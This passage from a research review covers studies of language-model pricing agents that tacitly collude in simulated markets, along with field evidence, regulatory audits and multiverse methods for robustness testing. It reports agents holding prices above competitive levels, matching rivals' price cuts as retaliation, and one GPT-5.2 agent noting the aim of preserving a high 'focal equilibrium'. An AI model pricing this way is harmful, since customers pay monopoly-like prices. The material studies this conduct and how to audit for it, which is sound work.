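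Profits in the smaller study were uncertain mainly because some agents charged too much. In six of the eight sessions, agents earned more than they would have under competition. In the other two, they set prices far above the monopoly level and earned 0.61 and 0.71 times the competitive profit. Customers paid the most in those two sessions, but the sessions lowered the average profit, and a high average profit might be taken as evidence of collusion. Something similar probably happened in the larger study, where the average price was above the median price and the average profit was below the median profit.

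Eight sessions are also too few to answer the question. Profit varied so much between sessions that a true gain of 22% would have reached statistical significance slightly less than 40% of the time. With 21 sessions, it would have done so more than 80% of the time.

The difference in session length also matters. GPT-5.2 started with high prices and lowered them slowly, and in two of the eight sessions prices were still falling at period 100. The pairs in those two sessions averaged well above the monopoly price over the scored periods, although one had dropped below it by the end. Longer sessions would probably have brought the smaller study's averages closer to the larger study's.

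Neither team tried GPT-5.2 with P2, so the replication confirms that this model charges high prices under P1 but doesn't show whether the wording still matters as much as it did for GPT-4. The only evidence from a newer OpenAI model suggests that the wording matters less. When Tran and Yu gave both prompts to gpt-oss-20b, the price index was 0.13 with P1 and 0.10 with P2, a difference that chance could explain.

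### Other models, longer runs

The gpt-oss models priced close to the competitive level in the same set-up, so P1 does not lead every capable model to set high prices. Tran and Yu had first confirmed that gpt-oss-20b could find the most profitable reply to a rival with a fixed price. Qwen3-8B, which they ran without such a check, reached a price index of 3.89 and earned less than a third of the competitive profit. Under their own simpler prompt, its price index was 1.86. Without a competence check, a study can easily mistake confusion for collusion.

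When Keppo and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-5-mini, the main effects had the same direction, but two patient agents priced 57 percent above the competitive level instead of 22 percent. With DeepSeek, hiding the rival's past prices from one agent lowered prices more than making one agent impatient did, while with GPT-5-mini impatience had the larger effect. A regulator would therefore draw different conclusions from the two models about which difference between firms best protects customers.

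*Policing an Invisible Handshake*, by Bagaria, Wai and colleagues from the consultancy Keystone, is a more direct challenge. They gave P1 to GPT-4o and o3-mini and ran eight sessions per model, with each pair playing for 3,000 periods, ten times as long as in the original study. Prices drifted down towards the competitive level, although GPT-4o's sometimes did not reach it. They found no sustained collusion and suggest that more advanced models are less likely to overcharge.

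This blog post deserves less weight than the papers because it has graphs but no average prices or statistical tests. GPT-4o found the best price as the only seller in just a third of runs, so it would have failed the test that Fish and colleagues used to choose their model. The post also changed both the model and the length of play, so its results don't show which made the difference. GPT-5.2, a more capable model than o3-mini, priced well above the competitive level for two teams.

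Still, the post's point about timing is serious. The o3-mini agents needed 500 to 700 periods to reach the competitive price, so an experiment that stopped at 300 would probably have reported their prices as supracompetitive. However, three of the GPT-5.2 sessions in Tran and Yu's study held almost the same prices for 70 periods or more, with no sign of a slow decline. Running GPT-5.2 for 3,000 periods would show whether such prices last. How much this matters to customers depends on how often firms change prices. If they change them every hour, 500 to 700 periods take three to four weeks, but if they change them once a day, customers overpay for 16 to 23 months.

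### Cooperation in newer models

Cooperation results have also changed with newer models. Piatti and colleagues found in 2024 that only the most powerful models could share a fishing lake or similar resource without destroying it. van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, reproduced most of the original results, then added models trained to reason, which did better than ordinary models of similar size. Older models improved a lot when the prompt stated the limits, while newer models were better at inferring them.

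Silverio (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model with only 14 billion parameters, could sustain the resource. The study also re-examined a prompt from the original paper that asks agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they do. The prompt still helped, apparently because of the numbers that came with it rather than the moral principle. In general, explicit numerical guidance worked better than abstract ethical prompts.

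Both replications suggest that some of the early failures came from poor arithmetic. An agent that can't work out how many fish can be caught sustainably may overfish even if it is trying to cooperate. If poor arithmetic was part of the problem, the early scores partly measured a skill that newer models have acquired, and they are weak evidence of how willing those models are to cooperate.

Reasoning does not help in every game. In the public goods game of *Corrupted by Reasoning*, the models that often refused to contribute were the reasoning models. The same ability may explain both results, since a model that calculates carefully can work out how much fishing the stock can survive in the fishing game, and how much it gains by not contributing in the public goods game.

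Replications of this kind are often small. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) had about 70 hours of computing time, which limited it to three runs per model and excluded the largest models. With three runs, the share of runs in which the resource survives can only be zero, one third, two thirds or one.

### What a deployment would change

Companies have begun to use generative AI for pricing. Besides Delta, Fish and colleagues list Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace. But Keppo and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that such systems were too recent to have produced public data at scale. For now, one has to infer from the experiments what would change in a real market.

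Practice with older pricing software suggests that many firms would not require a person to approve each price, though some might. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, report that, according to the developers of such software, a large majority of customers let it run without human intervention. Many commercial tools do let firms set minimum and maximum prices.

Either safeguard would probably catch mistakes before it caught collusion. One pair of GPT-5.2 agents settled on a price of about 2.56, at which both firms earned 39 percent less than they would have under competition, and a manager would soon ask why. The two pairs that settled near the monopoly price earned about 50 percent more than they would have under competition, so a manager who looked only at profit would have no reason to step in.

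Deployed agents would also face changing demand. In the standard duopoly, the agents can't see the demand formula, but it stays fixed, so an agent that stops adjusting its price after 30 periods, as Gemini did in Lee's markets, can keep a high price for the rest of the session. If costs rose or customers' tastes shifted, that agent would have to start experimenting again, and two sellers that rely on retaliation would have to find a new price that both accept. This could bring high prices down, although a rise in costs might also give both sellers an occasion to raise them together. Fish and colleagues added random noise, but it averaged out over time, so it doesn't test the effect of lasting shifts.

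Real sellers would also use different models from different suppliers, which can raise or lower prices depending on the mix. They would not know each other's instructions. Fish and colleagues quote a law firm that advises clients to disclose nothing publicly about their pricing algorithms, because an authority might interpret disclosure as a form of communication between competitors. Two competitors could still end up with the same instructions by unknowingly choosing the same pricing assistant from OpenAI's store for customised versions of ChatGPT, which offered several when the researchers looked.

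Private prompts might undo some of the collusion. A firm using P1 earned less than a rival using P2, so it would have a reason to change its prompt. If both firms then used P2, prices would be lower than with two P1 agents, though for GPT-4 they would still be above the competitive level. A firm might make several such changes over many months of competition, but no published experiment has let firms choose their prompts in this way.

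### Evidence from real markets

The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software that learns from data became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) examined these stations in a study also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. Stations must report their prices, so both the researchers and the software could track every competitor's prices.

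Nobody publishes a list of the stations that bought the software, so the researchers inferred adoption from behaviour. They looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed within four weeks. About a fifth of stations met the test, and most of the changes fell in the summer of 2017, which fits the timing of the software's release.

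Stations that buy software may differ from those that don't, for example because they expect better business. So the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, because a head office's decision to support the software should have little to do with conditions at one particular station. Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, report that adoption raised margins by about 15 percent. The effect was much stronger where a station had local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40 percent higher if all of them adopted than if none did.

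These percentages refer to the margin, not the price. In the standard duopoly, a competitive seller's margin is 0.47, and raising it by 40 percent would give a price of 1.66 and a price index of about 0.4. The comparison is loose because the two markets have little else in common, but it suggests that the field effect is within the range of the laboratory results and smaller than the largest of them.

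Where all stations had adopted the pricing software, they became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but not more likely to follow price rises. The authors compare this to punishment or price matching. Part of this finding follows from the method, since a faster reaction to rivals was one of the signs used to identify adopters. The difference between their responses to cuts and rises does not follow from the method, and it is the more interesting result. GPT-5.2 behaved similarly in the laboratory, where it tended to match price cuts, though the petrol software is older and works quite differently.

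*The rise of AI pricing* (Adams, Fang and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole US economy but in less depth. It counts a firm as using AI for pricing if the firm advertises a job that requires AI skills and mentions "pricing". Between 2010 and early 2024, these jobs rose more than tenfold as a share of all pricing jobs, peaking at 1.5 percent in 2021. Sales, employment and markups grew faster at firms that advertised them.

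The link between AI pricing and markups is small and only a correlation. According to the Kansas City Fed, a rise of one percentage point in a firm's share of AI pricing jobs is associated with cumulative markup growth of 0.3 percent. Large, productive firms were also more likely to adopt AI pricing. Adams and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of a monopolist that uses AI to learn about its customers. A monopolist has no rivals to collude with, so higher markups alone are not evidence of collusion.

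| Evidence | Setting | Does it involve language models? | What it can show about collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assad and colleagues | German petrol stations, software from 2017 | No | Margins rose most where all local competitors adopted |
| Adams and colleagues | US firms, 2010 to early 2024 | Not specifically; the peak came before ChatGPT | Little, since markups can rise without it |
| Project Vend | One small shop run by Anthropic's Claude | Yes | Nothing about competing agents, since there was one shop |

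The evidence doesn't include a case of language models competing on price in a real market. The petrol study shows that pricing software can raise margins in a real market, probably by softening competition, but the software had no prompts, so the study can't show how prompts affect the result. In Project Vend, a language model set real prices, but it had no second agent to compete against.

### What a regulator can examine

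Clark and Ershov note that in most jurisdictions, a firm that adopts pricing software on its own does not break competition law, even if prices rise. Two developments in 2026 show how US officials are adapting. In a May speech that Fish and colleagues quote, Daniel Glad, the Justice Department's acting deputy assistant attorney general for criminal enforcement, warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance." He said a company can't claim a serious compliance programme if nobody understands how its pricing technology works. According to Keppo and colleagues, the department's proposed settlement with RealPage, which makes pricing software for landlords, targets the use of competitors' nonpublic information.

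Glad's standard is hard to meet by reading the instructions. Some economists have proposed that authorities search pricing algorithms for collusive rules, because software, unlike an executive, has its rules written down. This works for a program that contains an explicit rule for punishing price cuts. Neither P1 nor P2 contains such a rule, so an authority that banned suspicious phrases would have allowed both, even though they led to very different prices.

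An agent's notes to itself are more revealing. One GPT-5.2 agent recorded the aim of "preserving the stable $1.81 focal equilibrium", which an investigator would want to see. But in the standard set-up the agent overwrites its notes every period, so earlier notes would survive only if the firm kept copies. Notes also do not prove how an agent acted. When Tran and Yu gave short-sighted GPT-5.2 agents a written plan to match price cuts, the agents did not carry it out.

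Prices have the advantage of reflecting whatever prompt, model and notes a firm actually uses. To learn from them as the petrol study did, an authority needs public price data from a whole country, a known date when the software arrived, and a way to separate adopters from other stations. Even then, the result is an average over many markets. It could justify investigating a particular pair of stations, but it couldn't show that the pair colluded.

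The remaining option is to test the whole system. Clark and Ershov suggest running algorithms through simulated scenarios in advance and flagging any that retaliate against price cuts to keep prices high. Running the test on language models is cheap, but building a realistic copy of the firm's market would cost far more. Tran and Yu spent $109 on all their GPT-5.2 pricing runs, including the forced price cuts.

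Such a test should use the deployed prompt, since another may give a different result. It should use the deployed memory too. When Fish and colleagues tested GPT-4 as the only seller, it found the best price in all 12 runs when it kept its notes between periods, but in only 6 of 12 when they erased them. The test also needs plausible rivals, because the same agent charges different prices against different opponents. A pass would no longer be valid once the firm changed any of these or the supplier replaced the model.

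An authority can't repeat all this for every firm that edits a prompt, which is a reason to place more of the burden on the firms. Germany's Monopoly Commission, which advises the federal government, raised this idea in 2018. It suggested that if evidence of harm emerged, firms suspected of an infringement might have to prove that their algorithm had not contributed to it, and the law might extend liability to software suppliers. Such a rule would give firms good reason to keep their old prompts and notes and to test their agents before each change.

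Data feeds may be the easiest part of the system to regulate, because an authority can check what information a firm receives without interpreting how a model uses it. Keppo and colleagues describe their experiment as direct evidence for the theory behind the RealPage case, because prices fell when one agent could not see its rival's past prices. The comparison is imperfect because they hid prices that any customer could see, while RealPage's software used private information from competing landlords. A closer test would let all agents see public prices and vary whether a shared supplier also gives them one another's private sales data.

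## How can a study show that its result does not depend on one configuration?

A firm testing its own pricing agent can use the prompt, memory and model it will deploy, but a researcher drawing conclusions about a model, or about language-model agents in general, has no single correct configuration to test. Social scientists face a similar problem when they can process the same data in dozens of reasonable ways, and have developed two closely related methods for it. In a multiverse analysis, they run a study under every defensible combination of choices, or a sample of them, and report all the results. A specification curve plots those results in order of size and shows which choices led to each one.

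### Listing, pruning and running the choices

Steegen et al. (2016) demonstrated multiverse analysis on two published surveys. The original researchers had found statistically significant results in both (p = 0.012 and p = 0.004) and concluded that single women are less religious at the fertile time of their menstrual cycle, while women in relationships are more religious at that time.

Steegen et al. first identified five choices involved in turning the raw answers into data for analysis, such as which days count as fertile and whether a woman who is dating one partner counts as single. Where possible, they took the alternatives for each choice from the original researchers' earlier papers. For the second survey, the options multiplied to 5 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 270 combinations. They removed 60 inconsistent combinations that used a woman's own estimate of her cycle length for one purpose and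 a calculated length for another. That left 210, and the same procedure left 120 for the first survey.

Steegen et al. ran the original test on every version of the data and found a significant effect in only 7 of the 120 versions of the first survey and 88 of the 210 versions of the second. Much of the variation in the second survey came from the choice of how to classify women who were dating, because one answer option covered both casual dating and a committed relationship. Steegen et al. recommend removing the need for such a choice, in this case by asking a clearer question. Clearer wording would also help with the ambiguous instruction to stay competitive in the persona that Ye et al. used.

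*Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) added the plot and a joint test. One of its examples is a study which found that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, supposedly because people take them less seriously. Five kinds of choice, such as whether to leave out the deadliest storms, gave 1,728 reasonable analyses. The estimates ranged from 1 fewer death to 12 more. Most had the predicted sign, but only 37 (2 percent) were statistically significant, fewer than the 5 percent expected by chance alone.

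All 1,728 analyses use the same storms, so their errors tend to be correlated, and the joint test has to account for this. Simonsohn and colleagues shuffled the names among the storms, which breaks any link between names and deaths, and reran every analysis. Repeating this many times shows what curves look like when names have no effect, and a researcher can compare the real curve with these.

### When a choice changes the data

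The survey answers and storm records had already been collected, so each further analysis took very little work. In an experiment with agents, testing a new prompt or history length requires new simulations. Researchers make only a few choices after the simulations, such as whether to score prices or profits and which periods to include. They can vary these by rescoring the saved runs.

New simulations also add noise. If runs of the same configuration have a standard deviation of 0.2 on the price index, the average of ten runs has a standard error of 0.06. If 108 configurations all had the same true index, the lowest and highest averages would lie about 0.16 below and above it, and the sorted curve would slope from chance alone. A curve of averages without confidence intervals therefore exaggerates how much the configuration matters.

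Researchers who study agents do have the advantage of controlling the experiment. Unlike hurricane researchers, who can't produce more hurricanes, they can do more runs wherever the results are unclear.

### A design with 108 configurations

Suppose a researcher wants to test whether letting two sellers exchange messages raises prices. The design has three wordings of the instructions with the same goal and advice, three history lengths (5, 30 and 100 periods), messages on or off, two demand systems and three models. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 108 configurations. None of these combinations is contradictory, but some would be if the design also included options to hide the rival's price and to tell agents to match it.

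Running each of the 108 configurations ten times, with two agents and 300 periods per run, takes 108 × 10 × 300 × 2 = 648,000 model calls, nearly four times as many as Lee made in the experiment with mixed models. If writing a message takes a separate call, the total rises to 972,000.

The 108 configurations form 54 pairs that differ only in messaging. Each pair gives one estimate of how much messages raise the index, and the specification curve is these 54 estimates sorted by size. For the joint test, the researcher shuffles the labels "on" and "off" among the 20 runs in each pair, recalculates the 54 differences and takes their median. After repeating this a few thousand times, the researcher compares the real median with the shuffled ones. If it is higher than nearly all of them, messages raised prices in at least some settings. The test uses saved runs, so it needs no further model calls.

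Fewer than ten runs per configuration are enough to answer this question. With the same standard deviation of 0.2, ten runs would give the average effect over all 54 pairs a standard error of 0.012. Two runs, a fifth as many, would give 0.027, which is small enough to detect an average effect of 0.1. However, the estimates for single pairs would be too noisy to interpret.

Another way to save calls is to run fewer configurations. A fractional design is a planned subset that keeps the options balanced, such as this one:

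| | 5 periods | 30 periods | 100 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording A | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
| Wording B | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 1 |
| Wording C | Model 3 | Model 1 | Model 2 |

Running each of the nine cells with and without messages, under both demand systems, takes 36 configurations. In the nine cells, each model is paired once with every wording and once with every history length. But each combination of wording and history length is tested on only one model, so an interaction between wording and history length can look like a difference between models.

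Suppose that wording B raises the index by 0.6 for every model when the history is 100 periods long, and that nothing else affects the index. In the full grid, this raises every model's average by 0.07. In the fraction, only Model 1 is tested with this combination, so its average rises by 0.2 while the others stay the same. The researcher would wrongly conclude that Model 1 is more inclined to collude. The fraction can still show whether the effect of messages differs between models, unless that difference depends on the combination of wording and history.

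A random sample avoids this built-in confusion, but chance determines which combinations it misses. The researcher could draw 18 of the 54 pairs and run both configurations in each, which again takes 36 configurations. On average, this would leave out 12 of the 27 combinations of wording, history and model, compared with 18 for the planned fraction. Drawing single configurations instead of pairs would be a mistake, because most would have no partner to compare with.

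| Design | Configurations | Runs of each | Model calls | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full grid | 108 | 10 | 648,000 | None among the listed choices |
| Full grid, fewer runs | 108 | 2 | 129,600 | Precise results for single configurations |
| Planned fraction | 36 | 10 | 216,000 | Can confuse interactions with differences between models |
| Random pairs | 36 | 10 | 216,000 | Some combinations, by chance |
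| One change at a time | 9 | 10 | 54,000 | All interactions |

The last row of the table describes the usual practice. The pricing ablations showed its weakness, because hiding the rival's price had about half as much effect when the agents read a summary as when they did not.

### Splitting the variation

A full grid also shows how much of the variation comes from each choice. A run's score is the overall average plus an effect of the wording, an effect of the model, an effect of the environment and so on, plus interactions, plus whatever differs between runs of the same configuration. When every configuration has the same number of runs, the variances of these parts add up to the total:

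total = wording + model + environment + other choices + interactions + seed.

"Seed" stands for the randomness in the models' answers and in the simulated market. The differences between runs of the same configuration give the seed part. To estimate the wording part, a researcher averages all runs with each wording and calculates how much these averages vary. Each average still contains some seed noise, so the researcher subtracts the variation that this noise alone would produce.

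In their traffic experiment, for example, Goodyear and colleagues varied three aspects of how GPT-4o agents saw the game's history and tested every combination. In the version with one equilibrium route, the type of feedback accounts for 37 percent of the variance between the eight configuration averages, the history format for 33 percent, whether agents saw everyone's choices for 19 percent, and interactions for the remaining 11 percent. These shares exclude variation between runs. They also depend on how different the options are. If the researchers had compared two similar tables as history formats, the share for format would have been close to zero.

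Three wordings are too few to estimate how much wording matters in general. If the effects of wordings can be treated as random draws from a normal distribution, their true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times the estimate from three wordings. With 20 wordings, the range narrows to 0.8 to 1.5 times the estimate. Using 20 wordings in the worked design makes 720 configurations. Running each one once takes 432,000 calls, a third fewer than the original plan, though a few configurations would need repeated runs to measure the noise.

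All these calculations should use the run as the unit of analysis. Ten runs contain 6,000 prices but only ten independent outcomes, because each price depends on the ones before it and the two sellers react to each other. If prices hardly move within a run, treating all 6,000 as independent makes the standard error look 24 times smaller than it is. Ye and colleagues avoid this by analysing whole runs. They also match the seeds between conditions.

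Even whole runs may not be fully independent. In Lee's experiment, one mixture of models scored very differently on consecutive days. Spreading each configuration's runs over several days, in random order, keeps such a shift from being mistaken for an effect of the prompt.

### Thousands of specifications

Multiverse studies used to require a great deal of human labour, but coding agents have greatly reduced that labour. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, July 2026) presents a curve of 4,392 specifications on whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. The researchers gave AI agents opposing or neutral beliefs about the answer and logged every analysis the agents tried. Of more than 6,000 analyses, 4,392 remained after quality control and a review for major errors.

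Seventy-one percent of the analyses gave a negative estimate. Analyses that used the number of immigrants already in a country tended to give negative estimates, while those that used new arrivals tended to give positive ones. The central 95 percent of estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis. The exercise cost about $100.

Miao and colleagues also propose an m-value, which measures how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone might have chosen. It is twice the share of analyses with results at least as extreme in the same direction. If 2 percent of analyses match or exceed a result, its m-value is 0.04. In a study of agents, a small m-value would indicate that a high collusion index came from an unusual configuration. But the m-value depends on the stated distribution of configurations, and a researcher can make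 any high price look unusual by filling that distribution with low-price interfaces.

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, applied the method using AI agents, which tried to rebuild the data for 324 finance and accounting papers and estimated 62,409 specifications. On average, an effect with a claimed direction kept its sign in 68 percent of specifications, but kept its sign and was statistically significant at the 10 percent level in only 25 percent. In 16 percent of papers with such a claim, a single choice decided the result. Some of this instability may come from the reconstruction, since the agents reproduced only 42 percent of the original estimates.

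*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) is the closest match to the worked design. The study crossed three data sets, four models and five personas, with about 5,000 runs. Moving from the most sceptical persona to the one that pushed hardest for confirmation raised the share of analyses supporting the hypothesis by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the data set. Crossing the personas with the models showed that the share rose with all four models.

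Their results also show a danger in discarding failed runs. An AI auditor rejected 21 percent of runs with the sceptical persona and 57 percent with the persona that pushed hardest, so the remaining runs were not equally representative. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting failed combinations instead of leaving them out. In a pricing study, a configuration in which a model can't produce readable prices should appear in the results as a failure.

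The AI analysts in these studies work separately on existing data, but experiments with interacting agents have used parts of the method. The main grid of *The Memory Curse* covered all 252 combinations of seven models, four games and nine history lengths, but no alternative wordings. The traffic experiment crossed its display options but used only one model. Ye and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that few simulation studies test whether a collective outcome holds under reasonable changes to the wording, memory or rules of interaction.

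### Matching the audit to the claim

Ye and colleagues propose a checklist called TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits in LLM Simulations) to help researchers decide what to vary. It lists eight kinds of design choice: the model, the agents' goals and traits, their reasoning, their memory, the rules of interaction, any intervention, the environment and the population. It also lists five kinds of representation choice: format, the order and placement of instructions, wording, the presentation of history, and the sequence of interaction. TRAILS leaves out choices about measurement, so an audit of a pricing study would have to add the form of the index and the scoring window.

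The checklist comes with an audit card, which has five steps. The researcher states the claim, classifies each choice, registers the changes and the criterion for keeping the claim, reports the results, and then limits the claim to what they support. Classification includes a judgement of "context relevance", meaning whether a choice corresponds to something that matters in the real phenomenon. If the claim is that messages raise the price index by at least 0.1, the four possible verdicts would look like this:

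| Verdict | Example |
|---|---|
| Robust | The rise is at least 0.1 under every change tested, with enough runs to be sure |
| Scope-limited | It reaches 0.1 only when customers are not very sensitive to price |
| Implementation-sensitive | It disappears when an equivalent wording replaces the original |
| Inconclusive | There are too few runs, or too few changes, to tell |

Ye and colleagues tried the card on their own simulations. They judged the claim of stable cooperation to be implementation-sensitive because of the results with the list persona. In doing so, they treated the persona's format as irrelevant, although the list also changed the emphasis. Their audit of the simulated social network was inconclusive because they had not specified how divided a network must be to count as an echo chamber. A pricing study could have the same problem if it did not define beforehand what index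 would count as collusion.

They also argue that stronger claims need stronger audits. An exploratory study should at least show that its result doesn't come from one prompt, seed or model. A claim about a mechanism, such as fear of retaliation, requires varying the agents, their memory, the rules and the environment. Claims that guide policy need the most thorough checks, particularly when the stakes are high or the simulation is very open-ended.

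No study can cover the whole checklist, so Ye and colleagues give three rules for choosing what to test. Researchers should vary what is most likely to affect the claimed mechanism, try a meaningful range of options instead of two similar ones, and test several model families before generalising about "LLM agents". These rules seem sensible, but the framework is designed for changing one component at a time, so it can miss interactions unless the researcher also varies components in combination (a crossed design).

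A study that does not do a stronger audit can make a weaker claim instead. In *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) recommend claiming only broad group-level patterns when agents' behaviour varies too little. Fewer than half of the 21 simulations of human societies they reviewed explicitly assessed this variation.

### What belongs in the grid?

Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, ask when options are arbitrary and when one is better justified than the rest. Including bad options in a grid alongside good ones can make a sound result look fragile. Mixing options that measure different things causes similar confusion.

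Gao and Xiao used a practical procedure in which an AI auditor rated each option as valid, questionable or invalid before anyone estimated the alternatives. The auditor also marked options that would change what the estimate measures. The main measure of robustness excluded the invalid and marked options. In the worked design, the three wordings are meant to be equivalent, but the other choices change the market or the agents. The researcher should therefore first compare the wordings within each of the 36 combinations of the other choices to see how fragile the result is, then compare the combinations with each other to see where it holds.

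A researcher can also bias the grid of configurations by adding or omitting options. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* (2025) proposes asking many people to suggest the options, which makes the grid harder to bias. For example, prompts could be written by people who don't know what result the researcher expects.

### Averages and worst cases

An average over a grid can be meaningless even if every cell is valid. The 12 pricing configurations that Bichler and colleagues ran in the standard duopoly have an average index of 0.70, but none scored between 0.56 and 0.97. The average also depends on how many variants of each kind they included. Without the three configurations that changed the length of the raw history, the average would be 0.58.

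Steegen et al. suggest that averaging the p-values of a multiverse makes sense if all the options are plausible, because the mean can then represent a study whose author picked the options at random. For agents, weighting each configuration by how often firms use it would be more informative, but nobody has published such figures. Without them, the spread of results and the average for each option are more useful than a single number for the whole grid.

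A safety assessor may care less about the average than about the worst plausible case. If one configuration in 20 led to the monopoly price and the rest to the competitive price, the average index would be 0.05, but customers of firms using that configuration would pay the full monopoly price. Random sampling is a poor way to find such cases, because a sample of a third of the configurations has a two-in-three chance of missing any particular one.

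But the highest result in a large grid is partly luck. In the example with 108 identical configurations, the highest average was about 0.16 too high. An assessor should therefore rerun the worst few configurations with new seeds and report only the new results. The search for the worst case should also be limited to plausible configurations, since a prompt that orders agents to fix prices would always produce the highest index.

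Requiring a result to hold in every configuration tested is too strict for most other purposes. Gao and Xiao point out that a true effect can lose statistical significance under options that add noise, and that requiring every check to pass gives authors a reason to report only the ones that do.

### Pre-registration and held-out prompts

Pre-registration means publishing a study's plan before collecting the data. It stops researchers from choosing the prompt that gives the most striking result, but it doesn't show what another prompt would have given. If Fish and colleagues had pre-registered only prompt P1, they would not have learned that P2 lowers prices. Simonsohn and colleagues therefore suggest pre-registering the whole curve. When that would take too many resources, Linde and colleagues recommend a "mini-multiverse" of the most important choices. This selection should also be pre-registered,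 because researchers can abuse their freedom to decide which choices are important.

Held-out prompts guard against the possibility that researchers have adjusted their instructions, perhaps without noticing, until the agents behaved as expected. The researchers develop the experiment with one set of wordings, then test the finding once on a new set that someone else has written. Machine-learning researchers use the same method to check that a model hasn't merely memorised its training examples.

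Testing a finding on a few held-out prompts cannot rule out that it fails on many others. If it holds for all of 10 held-out prompts, it could still fail for up to 26 percent of similar prompts (at 95 percent confidence). This limit falls to 14 percent with 20 prompts and to 5 percent with 59. These figures assume that the prompts are a random sample of those of interest and that each is run enough times to judge reliably whether the finding holds. Prompts from a single author are unlikely to be such a sample.

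A multiverse analysis is better for finding out which choices matter, and held-out prompts are better for checking an existing finding, so a study can benefit from using both. In the messaging example, a researcher could run the full grid with two runs per configuration, choose the settings where messages seem to matter most, and test the effect there on 20 new wordings. With both messaging conditions and two runs of each, this test would take 48,000 calls per setting. The new wordings can be used as a check only once, because a researcher who revises the experiment after seeing the results has started to fit it to those wordings.
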